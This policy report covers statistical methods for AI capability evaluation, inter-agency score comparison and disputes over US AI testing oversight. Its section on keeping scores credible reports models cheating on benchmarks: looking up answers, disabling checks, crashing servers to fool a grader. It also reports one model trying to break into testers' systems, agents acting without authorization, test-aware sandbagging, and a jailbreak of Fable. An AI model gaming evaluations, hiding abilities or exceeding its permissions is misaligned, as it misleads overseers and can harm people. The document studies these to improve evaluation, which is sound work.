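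A score of 62% on 200 tasks can measure either how often the model solves those tasks or how often it would solve the much larger set of tasks like them. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), which the Center and another NIST laboratory published in February 2026, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

The best estimate may be 62% in both cases, but the uncertainty is different. If the tester runs each of $n$ tasks $k$ times, the 95% margin is approximately

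$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(B+\frac{W}{k}\right)}.$$

Here $B$ is the variance between tasks, or how much the model's chance of success differs from one task to another. $W$ is the variance within tasks, or how much its results on the same task change from run to run. For benchmark accuracy, the tester leaves out $B$ because the tasks are fixed.

Suppose a model always solves 84 of the tasks, never solves 36, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 80. Its benchmark accuracy is 62%, $B$ is 0.1356 and $W$ is 0.1.

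| Number of runs | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 points | 6.7 points |
| 10 | 1.4 points | 5.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.1 points |

Repeating the same 200 tasks can never bring the second margin below 5.1 points, because the designers may have happened to write unusually easy or hard tasks. Only adding tasks would reduce it further. As a shortcut, many evaluators divide the standard deviation of the results by $\sqrt{n}$. According to NIST, the resulting margin is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

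Security officials should usually want generalized accuracy, since real attackers will face networks that are not in the benchmark. But the calculation assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of those networks. If the designers left out a common type of network, the margin will not reflect the omission.

AI 800-3 also demonstrates a method called a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each task along with the ability of each AI model. In a simple version, a model with ability $a$ solves a task of difficulty $d$ with probability $p$, where

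$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a-d.$$

When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving a task. When ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. NIST applied the method to 22 models on three benchmarks and often got narrower margins of error than with simpler methods. It also found that the difficulty labels on a set of science questions were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. A threshold such as "solves half the expert-level tasks" could therefore be misleading if people assigned the levels. But the method relies on more assumptions than simpler ones do, and agencies would have to agree on those too.

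### Two agencies, one model, two scores

Suppose the government designates a model as dangerous if it scores 60% or more on a set of 200 tasks. Agencies A and B run the same model on the same tasks with different setups. The model solves 124 tasks (62%) at A and 108 (54%) at B, so A would designate it as dangerous and B would not.

An official who saw only the two percentages might treat them as independent samples. The 95% margin for the gap would then be

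$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}
=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{200}+\frac{0.54\times0.46}{200}}\approx 0.096.$$

The gap of 8 points is smaller than this margin of 9.6 points, so the official would conclude that it could be chance.

But the agencies used the same tasks, and they can compare the results one by one. The model solved 96 tasks at both agencies and 64 at neither. It solved 28 only at A and 12 only at B. With $b=28$ and $c=12$, the margin is

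$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}
=\frac{1.96}{200}\sqrt{40-\frac{16^2}{200}}\approx 0.061.$$

The gap is now larger than the margin of 6.1 points, so it is distinguishable from zero. The margin shrinks because a hard task tends to be hard at both agencies, and matching the results by task removes that shared variation. If the setups were equally good, each of the 40 tasks on which the agencies differ would be equally likely to favor either agency, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would happen less than 2% of the time.

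A's setup therefore probably gets better performance from the model. But the model could still belong on either side of the 60% threshold, which is within the margin of error of both scores (6.7 points for A and 6.9 for B). Averaging the scores to 58% would not help, because no attacker uses the average of two setups. If the concern is what a capable attacker could do, and the successes at A are genuine, officials should give A's score more weight.

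### Related tasks

These formulas assume that the tasks are independent of one another. Benchmarks often contain families of related tasks, such as ten programs with the same type of flaw. A model that can exploit the flaw in one program will probably succeed on several others, so the ten results contain less information than ten unrelated tasks would. If each family has $m$ tasks and the results within a family have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of tasks is

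$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 200 tasks in families of 10 and a correlation of 0.2 between tasks in the same family, the effective number of tasks is 200/2.8, or about 71. The margin of error on A's score grows from 6.7 points to 11.3.

The gap between A and B may then no longer be distinguishable from zero, depending on how strongly the differences between the agencies' results are correlated within a family. If that correlation is also 0.2, the matched margin grows from 6.1 points to 10.2. The margin is larger than the gap at any correlation above about 0.08.

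When an agency enlarges a benchmark, adding new families of tasks is a better use of money than enlarging the existing ones. Doubling each family to 20 tasks would bring the total to 400 but the effective number only to about 83. Adding 20 new families of 10 would bring the effective number to about 143, though this is harder because someone has to think of 20 new types of problem.

### What agencies have to share

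Agencies A and B would need to exchange seven pieces of information to find out why their scores differ.

| What to share | What to record | Why it affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Task version | The exact tasks, including corrections | Fixing 10 faulty tasks out of 200 can move a score by up to 5 points |
| Tools | Agent software, other programs and internet access | A model may need a tool to finish a task that it understands |
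| Attempts | Tries per task and the rule for combining them | One success in three tries is much easier than three in a row |
| Token budget | The limit per task and the amount of reasoning the model may do | A model that runs out of tokens can look incapable |
| Grader | The answer key or marking guide, and any AI judge's version | Two judges may mark the same answer differently |
| Model version | The exact release, the company hosting it and any compression | Hosts can serve the same model with different capabilities |
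| Safeguard settings | Filters, trained refusals and any jailbreaks | A refusal can look like a lack of ability |

The International Network holds that testers comparing models should always score them the same way, but may vary the prompts and settings if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Agencies could report two scores, one from a shared standard setup and one from the tester's best effort. The standard score would allow fair comparisons, and the other would show what a skilled user might achieve. Producing both scores would cost more, but the standard run could be fairly cheap.

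Agencies with classified tests could share most of this information without revealing any tasks, for example by giving a secret set of tasks a version number. Task-by-task comparison is harder because both agencies must run the same tasks and share each result. According to the Princeton University comment, AI 800-2 suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual tasks. Only people with clearances could see those results for classified tasks.

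Even if all seven items match, the scores may differ slightly, since models can give different answers to the same prompt. The agencies could check their setups by testing the same reference model, an open-weight model that they keep unchanged. If A and B got clearly different scores, they would know to look for a fault in one of the setups before testing anything new. This is close to NIST's ordinary work of supplying reference materials.

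### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of 60% means little without a comparison. Officials might choose it because professional security testers solve 60% of the same tasks in a day, or because an earlier model scored 60% and criminals then used it successfully. The right threshold also depends on how a model is used. The Princeton University researchers point out that 90% accuracy may be good enough for a system that assists a person but too low for one that works alone.

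Officials also have to weigh the two possible mistakes. Let $q$ be the probability that a model is dangerous, $M$ the cost of missing a dangerous model, and $F$ the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when

$$q>\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If missing a dangerous model (a harm of $M$) is nine times as harmful as a false alarm ($F$), officials should act once the probability that the model is dangerous ($q$) reaches 10%. The threshold rises to 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful. A measurement agency can help estimate $q$ from test scores and other evidence, but the values of $M$ and $F$ are political judgments.

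The threshold also needs a rule for uncertain scores. Under a cautious rule, the government would designate a model if any part of its 95% range reached 60%. A's range runs from about 55% to 69% and B's from about 47% to 61%, so both agencies would designate the model. Under a permissive rule, the whole range would have to be at or above 60%, and neither agency would designate it. Either rule would end the disagreement in this example, but under the cautious one, an agency could designate more models by using fewer tasks, which widens the range, while a developer would benefit from a larger benchmark. The rule therefore has to include a minimum number of tasks.

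More tasks would help with borderline scores, but the number needed grows quickly. To be confident that a true rate of 62% was above 60%, A would need a margin of error of about 2 points, which takes roughly 2,260 independent tasks. It may take less work to accept that some models are borderline and examine those more closely.

A threshold also applies only to the setup officials chose it for. If B adopted A's tools next year, the same model could score 62% instead of 54%, and B would have to retest older models or adjust the threshold. The NSA director faces the same choices in setting the classified threshold for hacking.

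### DualChem

Scale AI's DualChem, a chemistry benchmark published in October 2026, is an example of a private firm building a metric for the government. Scale and the Center developed it under a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, which lets a federal agency and a company do research together. Sehwag (2026) explains in *Introducing DualChem* that government experts helped decide the scope and the categories of questions. The questions cover subjects such as designing molecules and purifying chemicals, and they contain no openly malicious instructions.

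Besides testing whether the models answered correctly, Scale gave the tasks to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model's help and 48% with it. This 16-point gain is closer to the government's concern than a model's own score, because it measures what a person can do with the model. The Center's draft on uplift, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers tests of this kind. But people with chemistry degrees are not novices, and answering questions is easier than making a chemical in a laboratory. The 2025 virus trial is a good reason not to assume that the same gain would appear in laboratory work.

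Scale also found that the models' danger ratings agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings, and that the models answered questions they had flagged as dangerous. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that the team had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit was low, but found no such pattern. This suggests that training a model to notice dangerous questions won't be enough to make it handle them well.

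The agencies would need to report accuracy, the gain to users and refusals separately, rather than combining them into one number, and decide what level of each is acceptable. A model that refused every question, for example, would give no dangerous help but would also be useless to chemists.

The accuracy figures seem precise enough to compare models. If the 600 questions were independent, the best score of about 67% would have a margin of error of under 4 points, far smaller than its lead over the average score of about 50%. Even if the questions came in families of 10, with a correlation of 0.2 within each family, the margin would be only about 6 points.

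The argument for using a private firm is that the Center is small and can't hire experts in every field. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the company "could easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. The 20-month wait for DualChem makes "easily" doubtful, though later benchmarks may take less time.

The main concern is Scale's independence, because it builds testing systems for private companies as well as governments and could end up testing a customer's model. The government should require Scale to disclose such contracts, though they wouldn't prove the results were biased. Scale also developed the questions, tested the models and announced the results, so an error in its setup could affect every result. The Center could guard against this by rerunning the tests on a few models and having independent chemists mark a sample of the answers.

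The government would also need its own copy of the questions and the marking guide, and the right to let other agencies use them. Without these, Homeland Security would have to go back to Scale whenever it wanted to test a new model, and Scale could set the price.

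## How scores are kept credible

Agencies that agree on a metric can still get a misleading score. The model may have had access to the answers, found a shortcut or detected that it was being tested. The tasks may be too easy, or the marking may be wrong. A margin of error covers only chance variation, so it doesn't account for these problems.

### Test questions in the training data

A model trained on a published benchmark may reproduce answers it couldn't have worked out. Hacking benchmarks are especially exposed to this problem because designers often build them from real software flaws, which security researchers describe in public, sometimes with working attack code.

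In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench. The model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the consultancy noze. Much of the gap could come from the model remembering the older flaws from its training, but the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit. A tester could check by running an older model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public. If that model did about equally well on both versions, difficulty would not explain the gap.

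The usual way to prevent models from being trained on test questions is to keep the questions secret or write new ones often. Secrecy is harder to maintain with closed models, which usually run on the developer's computers. The agency has to send its questions to those computers and rely on the developer's promise not to keep the questions or train on them.

### Agents that cheat

An agent with internet access can look up an answer during the test instead of remembering it. In 2025 the Center's staff searched their old test logs for this and other shortcuts. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what testers want a task to measure and how the task works, so that a success no longer shows the ability in question. This definition applies whether or not the model broke a stated rule or understood what the testers wanted, because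 the score is wrong either way.

CAISI staff had several AI models read each log and flag suspicious solutions. At first the models flagged too much, including every internet search, so the staff narrowed the rules as they checked the results by hand. The models became more reliable once they could compare each solution with the intended one. People confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported, but the models could have missed others, so the reported rates are minimums.

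| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of attempts that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Disabled checks in the program | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, the Center's version (attacking known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

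On one CVE-Bench task, OpenAI's GPT-4o had to write a request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. The grading software checked only whether the server was down, so it counted this as a success.

A cheating rate of 4.8% could affect a decision. If a model solved 57% of the tasks properly and cheated on another 5%, it would score 62% and pass a 60% threshold. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that sticks to the intended task scores lower than an equally able one that takes shortcuts.

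Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models the Center checked on Cybench guessed at the secret answer at least once, and every guess was wrong.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it checked had tried to cheat on its hacking tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs. That figure includes failed attempts, so it does not show that cheating has risen sharply since the Center's study.

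More capable models did not cheat more often in the British tests. But CAISI's *Background* describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models deliberately impossible tasks, and there the more capable models generally did cheat more often. How often a model cheats seems to depend heavily on the tasks and on how the developer trained it.

One of the British tasks was impossible by accident. The model kept working on it and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

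Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models in the British study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. So testers have to read the logs, which slows them down. UK AISI reported that cheating had significantly affected an evaluation that METR, an independent testing group, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends reviewing logs with AI tools and human checks, closing loopholes, and stating the rules clearly in the prompt. Testers should then fail or discard any run that breaks the rules. CAISI rewrote its CVE-Bench instructions to allow models to download the target's source code, forbid them from looking up an attack, and require them to use the intended flaw.

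It also recommends that each benchmark come with a standard specification of what the model may use. The Center had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading logs the others had posted.

The Center decided to run its programming tests fully offline, but to let models in hacking tests install software and visit approved sites. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a real attacker can read manuals online but won't find a walkthrough for a flaw that nobody has discovered. Full internet access is also risky. When UK AISI allowed it and switched off the developers' filters during a 2026 exercise, AI agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

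### Models that notice a test

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-4) reports that some models can detect when they are being tested. Such a model could look safer than it is. It might refuse dangerous requests from testers but answer the same requests from customers. It might also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

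Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In an April 2026 post, *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, UK AISI described running an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a closed test environment. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one human operator and a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment examined what an agent can learn, so it is not evidence that the agent would then behave differently.

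To find out whether a model behaves differently when it sees clues that it is being tested, a tester can run the same requests with and without those clues. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 dangerous requests when the files around it mention a testing institute, and 70 of 100 when they look like an ordinary company's. The 20-point gap is about twice the margin of error, so the clues probably changed the model's behavior, and the tester should rely on the lower figure.

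Even if the two figures match, the model may have recognized both setups as tests. A stronger check would compare test results with a sample of real conversations, but developers hold those, and customers may not want the government to read them.

### Tests that become too easy

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when every leading model gets nearly full marks, because it can no longer show which model is best or how fast models are improving. Hacking tests have become saturated very quickly, including Britain's cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help.

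"The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before.

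The institute then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

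The result has some limits because the developers' safeguards were off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. Other tests were still hard enough to be useful. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the company's "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of its "Elite" ones.

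UK AISI also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs to do them. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its November estimate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models then beat the faster trend. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, if a tester took five months to build a cyber range, models could handle tasks about twice as long by the time it was finished.

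This is a problem for a fixed threshold. A rule restricting any model that solved Zero Energy in half its runs would not have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored zero, but would have applied to both Astra models, which scored 100%. Later models would probably all reach the threshold too, so the test could not show which of them needed the most attention. Officials would then need a harder test and a new threshold.

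Keeping the same percentage would be a mistake. Under the simple statistical model that NIST describes in AI 800-3, a model's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. Suppose the new tasks are two units harder than the old ones. A model that scored 60% on the old test has an ability 0.41 units above the old difficulty, because $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. On the new test its expected score is

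$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.41-2)}}\approx 17\%.$$

The equivalent threshold is therefore 17%. If officials kept the threshold at 60%, they would exempt models that scored as high as 91% on the old test, probably without meaning to.

Testers have to run the same models on both tests to estimate how much the tests differ in difficulty. UK AISI did this in the 2026 exercise that led to the incident, running seven models on an old range and a new one. But a score of 0% or 100% on either test reveals little about the size of the difference. Agencies therefore need to build and link the new test while some models still get middling scores on the old one. Counting how many steps of an attack a model completes would also help, since it gives partial scores to models that don't complete the whole attack.

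OpenAI says a model can reach its top danger level, "Critical", by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI avoids tying the level to any one benchmark, so the definition can outlast any particular test, but somebody still has to judge which results meet it.

### Errors in grading

A grader's mistakes do not simply cancel out. Suppose an AI judge accepts 95% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect ones. If a model's true score is $p$, the judge will report about

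$$0.95p+0.05(1-p).$$

The judge's errors make a model that answers 10% of questions correctly appear to score 14%, and one that answers 90% correctly appear to score 86%, which narrows the apparent gap between weak and strong models. This could be a serious problem when measuring rare but dangerous abilities, because a model that got nothing right would still appear to score 5%.

The human-marked sample that the International Network recommends would also let the agency estimate the judge's two error rates and correct the score. The sample should include answers from each model, since one model's style of writing may lead the judge to make more errors than another's. The correction won't help if the experts and the judge use the same faulty answer key.

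Agencies could also share a set of old logs with known grades, including some cases of cheating. Each agency would run its grading system on the set and see what it missed. The Center already stores its human reviewers' decisions for reuse, so it could supply part of the set.

### Changes after deployment

A correct score can go out of date once people start using a model, because the vendor may update the model or an agency may use it for different work. Engineers call gradual changes of this kind "drift".

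For AI 800-4, the Center held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The document divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is dependable, how people interact with the system, security, legal compliance and wider effects on society.

The paper mainly lists unsolved problems. Participants said they lacked trusted standards and did not always know what to measure or where to report a fault. Developers, hosting companies and users each see only part of what happens, and their logs may contain personal data that they can't legally share.

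An agency can still do two fairly simple checks. A benefits office, for example, could rerun the same 200 old files every month and also have experts mark a fresh sample of current ones. If accuracy falls on both, the model or its settings have probably changed. If it falls only on the current files, they probably differ from the old ones, perhaps because a new law has brought in more complicated claims.

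A model can become more dangerous without changing when people build better tools for it or spend more on computing. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the computing limit in its tests let agents solve harder tasks. National security testers may therefore need to retest an unchanged model six months after it scored below a threshold.

### NIST's blind tests

NIST has tested technologies such as biometrics for decades, and its procedure for testing face recognition deals with several of these problems. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the developers cannot see. It measures how often the software wrongly matches photographs of two different people and how often it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

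A fair comparison of matching products has to hold either false matches or missed matches constant. If product A misses 1% of true matches and product B misses 2%, A may look better only because its setting is more lenient, which also produces more false matches. NIST can adjust both products to make, say, one false match in a million comparisons, and then see which misses fewer true matches.

In July 2026 NIST started a similar program for AI models, the AI Technology Evaluation. The laboratory that runs it is separate from the Center. Outside organizations supply unpublished data and a task, and developers submit models. NIST tests every model with the same data and scoring rules. It plans a public leaderboard that lists each model with its score, the metric and the uncertainty.

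The first three tasks involve interpreting images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The program began with results from one model, and the evaluation period opened in August. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks, but says the timing depends on its capacity and on how many organizations take part. For now, NIST warns users in its *FAQs* not to expect similar performance on other data.

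The program is a good way to prevent training on test items and to compare models fairly. It is less suited to finding a model's most dangerous abilities, partly because it is voluntary and a developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline to take part. Face recognition is also much easier to test than hacking, because whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer and the software can't search the web for it.

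### Comparing laboratories

Measurement agencies often check laboratories by having several of them measure the same sample. For AI, the sample would be an unchanged reference model and a fixed set of tasks. Each agency would test the model separately and submit its results before seeing anyone else's.

Suppose four agencies each run the same tasks three times. Three average 61%, 62% and 63%, the fourth averages 54%, and no agency's own runs differ by more than two points. The fourth agency should look for a cause such as a missing tool or a smaller computing budget, because its error is consistent and more runs would not fix it. If only two agencies had run the tasks, a gap between their scores would not show which one had the problem.

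Agreement between laboratories is weaker evidence that a score is correct if they share equipment. Inspect, the British institute's testing software, is free for anyone to use, and the Center's advice on dealing with cheating recommends one of Inspect's features. If every agency used Inspect, a fault in it could give them all the same wrong score.

The closest thing to such a program is the Center's work with UK AISI. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff. They published reports on their pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 that December. In July 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

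A joint report pools expertise, but it may hide disagreements if the partners agree on one setup before they start, so separate tests can reveal more. The Center estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the closed models in hacking. UK AISI, using its own tests, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind. The estimates are consistent, which is fairly good evidence that neither institute made a large mistake. Outsiders could compare them only because both institutes published their results, but the Center had stopped publishing its research by November.

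### Linking secret and public results

Reference tasks could also connect the NSA's classified test with the Center's unclassified one. Both agencies would add the same 100 unclassified but unpublished tasks to their own tests, and the NSA would not have to reveal any of its secret ones.

Suppose a model solves 35% of the NSA's secret tasks and 58% of the Center's own tasks. If it solves 70% of the reference tasks at both agencies, their setups are probably about equally good, and the secret tasks are harder. If it solves 45% of the reference tasks at the NSA and 70% at the Center, the setups differ. Allowing one attempt at the NSA and two at the Center would produce roughly that gap, since $1-0.55^2$ is about 70%.

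Once the setups match, the agencies can estimate how much harder the secret tasks are. On the scale used for the two British ranges, the difference is

$$\ln\frac{0.58}{0.42}-\ln\frac{0.35}{0.65}\approx 0.94.$$

A model that scored 80% on the Center's tasks would then be expected to score about 61% on the NSA's. The Center could use this estimate to warn the NSA early that a model might pass the classified threshold. If the actual NSA score were 30%, both agencies would know to look for a mistake or for a skill that only one of the tests measures.

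The agencies would need to try this with several models before relying on it, because the two tests may measure different kinds of hacking. A model could be good at attacking websites, which the Center might test heavily, but poor at attacking the military equipment in a secret test. The agencies should also replace the reference tasks a few at a time, since replacing them all at once would prevent comparison with earlier results.

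Publishing the link would carry some risk. A developer that knew both the classified threshold and the difference in difficulty could train a model to score just below the threshold. The NSA could prevent this by sharing the figures only with cleared staff at the Center. The public would then have to trust the agencies' claim that the two tests agreed, but people outside the NSA would have checked it.

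## Who controls the findings and whether anyone must act on them

A sound test result does little good if the testers can't report it or the officials in charge can ignore it. In 2026 the Center lost two directors and stopped publishing most of its results, and White House offices reportedly took more control over its senior staff. Documents and named officials confirm only part of this, and the rest comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

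### The Center's directors and its reports

In April the Center got a new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. The White House removed Burns four days later, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Khanna wrote in August that "many believe" this was the motive, but neither names an official who confirmed it. The removal of the May web page about the testing agreements is easier to confirm, since anyone could see that it was gone. But the reported reason for removing the page came from the press, and Commerce gave no explanation.

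The account of the order to stop publishing also relies on anonymous sources. On June 9 The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the Center to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the June 2 executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal linked the pause to fears that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that the Center was already doing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the pause, saying only that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

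The security argument has some force, because attackers would learn which model to try from a report that one is unusually good at attacking power grids. But most of the Center's published results are scores on named benchmarks, and developers release similar scores themselves. Security is therefore a much stronger reason to remove a few details from a report than to withhold all of it.

Some reports still came out during the pause. In July the Center published its 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, and UK AISI and CAISI released joint findings on Kimi K3. The officials may have exempted Chinese models, or allowed these two reports as exceptions. Khanna complained that the Center no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship. The June order can't fully explain that gap, because the Center had already left the subject out of its DeepSeek V4 Pro report in May. The Center had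 stopped publishing its research by November, but it issued draft guidance on uplift after the autumn renaming, so the halt seems to cover results on particular models and not work on methods.

The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Khanna's letter describes his departure as a resignation in one paragraph and, citing press reports, as an ouster in another. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

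Reuters reported in October, citing an unnamed White House official, that three senior officials would move to the White House. The official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the Center's leaders closer to the White House's decisions on AI. ABC News based its November account of informal reporting to the White House on two unnamed former officials. Neither account shows that Commerce has formally given up control of the Center.

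Working closer to the White House could help the Center, because officials who regularly hear from the testers are more likely to use their results. Some people also expect the change to bring more money. Kratsios, one of the two officials the staff would report to, told a House committee in July that the Center "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

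Critics worry that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry, though there is no public evidence that anyone has done so. An informal arrangement makes such pressure hard to detect, because an official can ask for softer wording by phone and leave no record.

### Senator Budd's letter

Budd (2026), a Republican senator, responded to the reported halt in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. Lutnick, the secretary formally in charge of the Center, got only a copy, which suggests that Budd thought the White House was making the decisions.

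Budd supported the NSA's role, called its expertise "critical" for dealing with the security risks of leading models, and wanted the agency to work with the Center. But Budd asked the White House to let the Center publish its research "to the extent possible", and argued that published findings help other researchers and help companies avoid unsafe Chinese models.

The phrase "to the extent possible" would still let the White House withhold anything it considered too sensitive. But Budd's position is more sensible than choosing between the two agencies, because the NSA can run secret tests while the Center publishes the results of unclassified ones.

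Without the Center's reports, the public loses a baseline of results from one tester using similar methods over time. Developers' own scores are a poor substitute because each company chooses its tests and settings. Britain's institute, UK AISI, partly fills the gap. In December, UK AISI, not an American agency, told the public that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's hardest simulated network.

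### The dispute over the framework

The White House has also refused to release the August framework for testing models. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested it on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to federal records unless an exemption applies. The group sued ONCD, OSTP, Commerce and the Treasury on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) presented the group's argument that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could use them, without outside oversight.

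In mid-September the government produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework's text and its legal basis. On October 30 ONCD answered for all four agencies, saying it was withholding all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted.

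ONCD did supply a list of the records, which shows that the framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies that identify the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest message is dated June 25, so the government was clearing companies' early customers about five weeks before it finished the framework. ONCD cited a draft executive order from May as the legal authority for the framework, but it also withheld that draft.

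ONCD withheld the messages partly because the partners' names came from confidential customer lists, which seems a fair reason to hide the names. It cited national security among its grounds for withholding the framework. That claim is harder to accept because the exemption protects only properly classified records, and Constantin had reported in August that the framework was unclassified. Either the report was wrong, the government classified the framework later, or the claim is weak. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the claim by early November.

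The secrecy also affects Congress. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that legislators need the document while they write their own rules for frontier models.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On June 12 the Commerce Department, the Center's parent, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had helped to test one of them. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to an August letter from five Democratic U.S. senators (2026).

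A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government did not publish it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), it was probably an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export license. Commerce had often used such letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

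The US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, which would have unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. In June the government had a narrower jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later said it came from a report by Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic argued that GPT-5.5 and other public models could do the same without a jailbreak.

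Transformer reports that the Center also seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that the results seem to have had little influence. It attributes the decision to a contest among White House aides, business leaders and cabinet members. It also cites a Politico list of the officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, none of whom worked at the Center.

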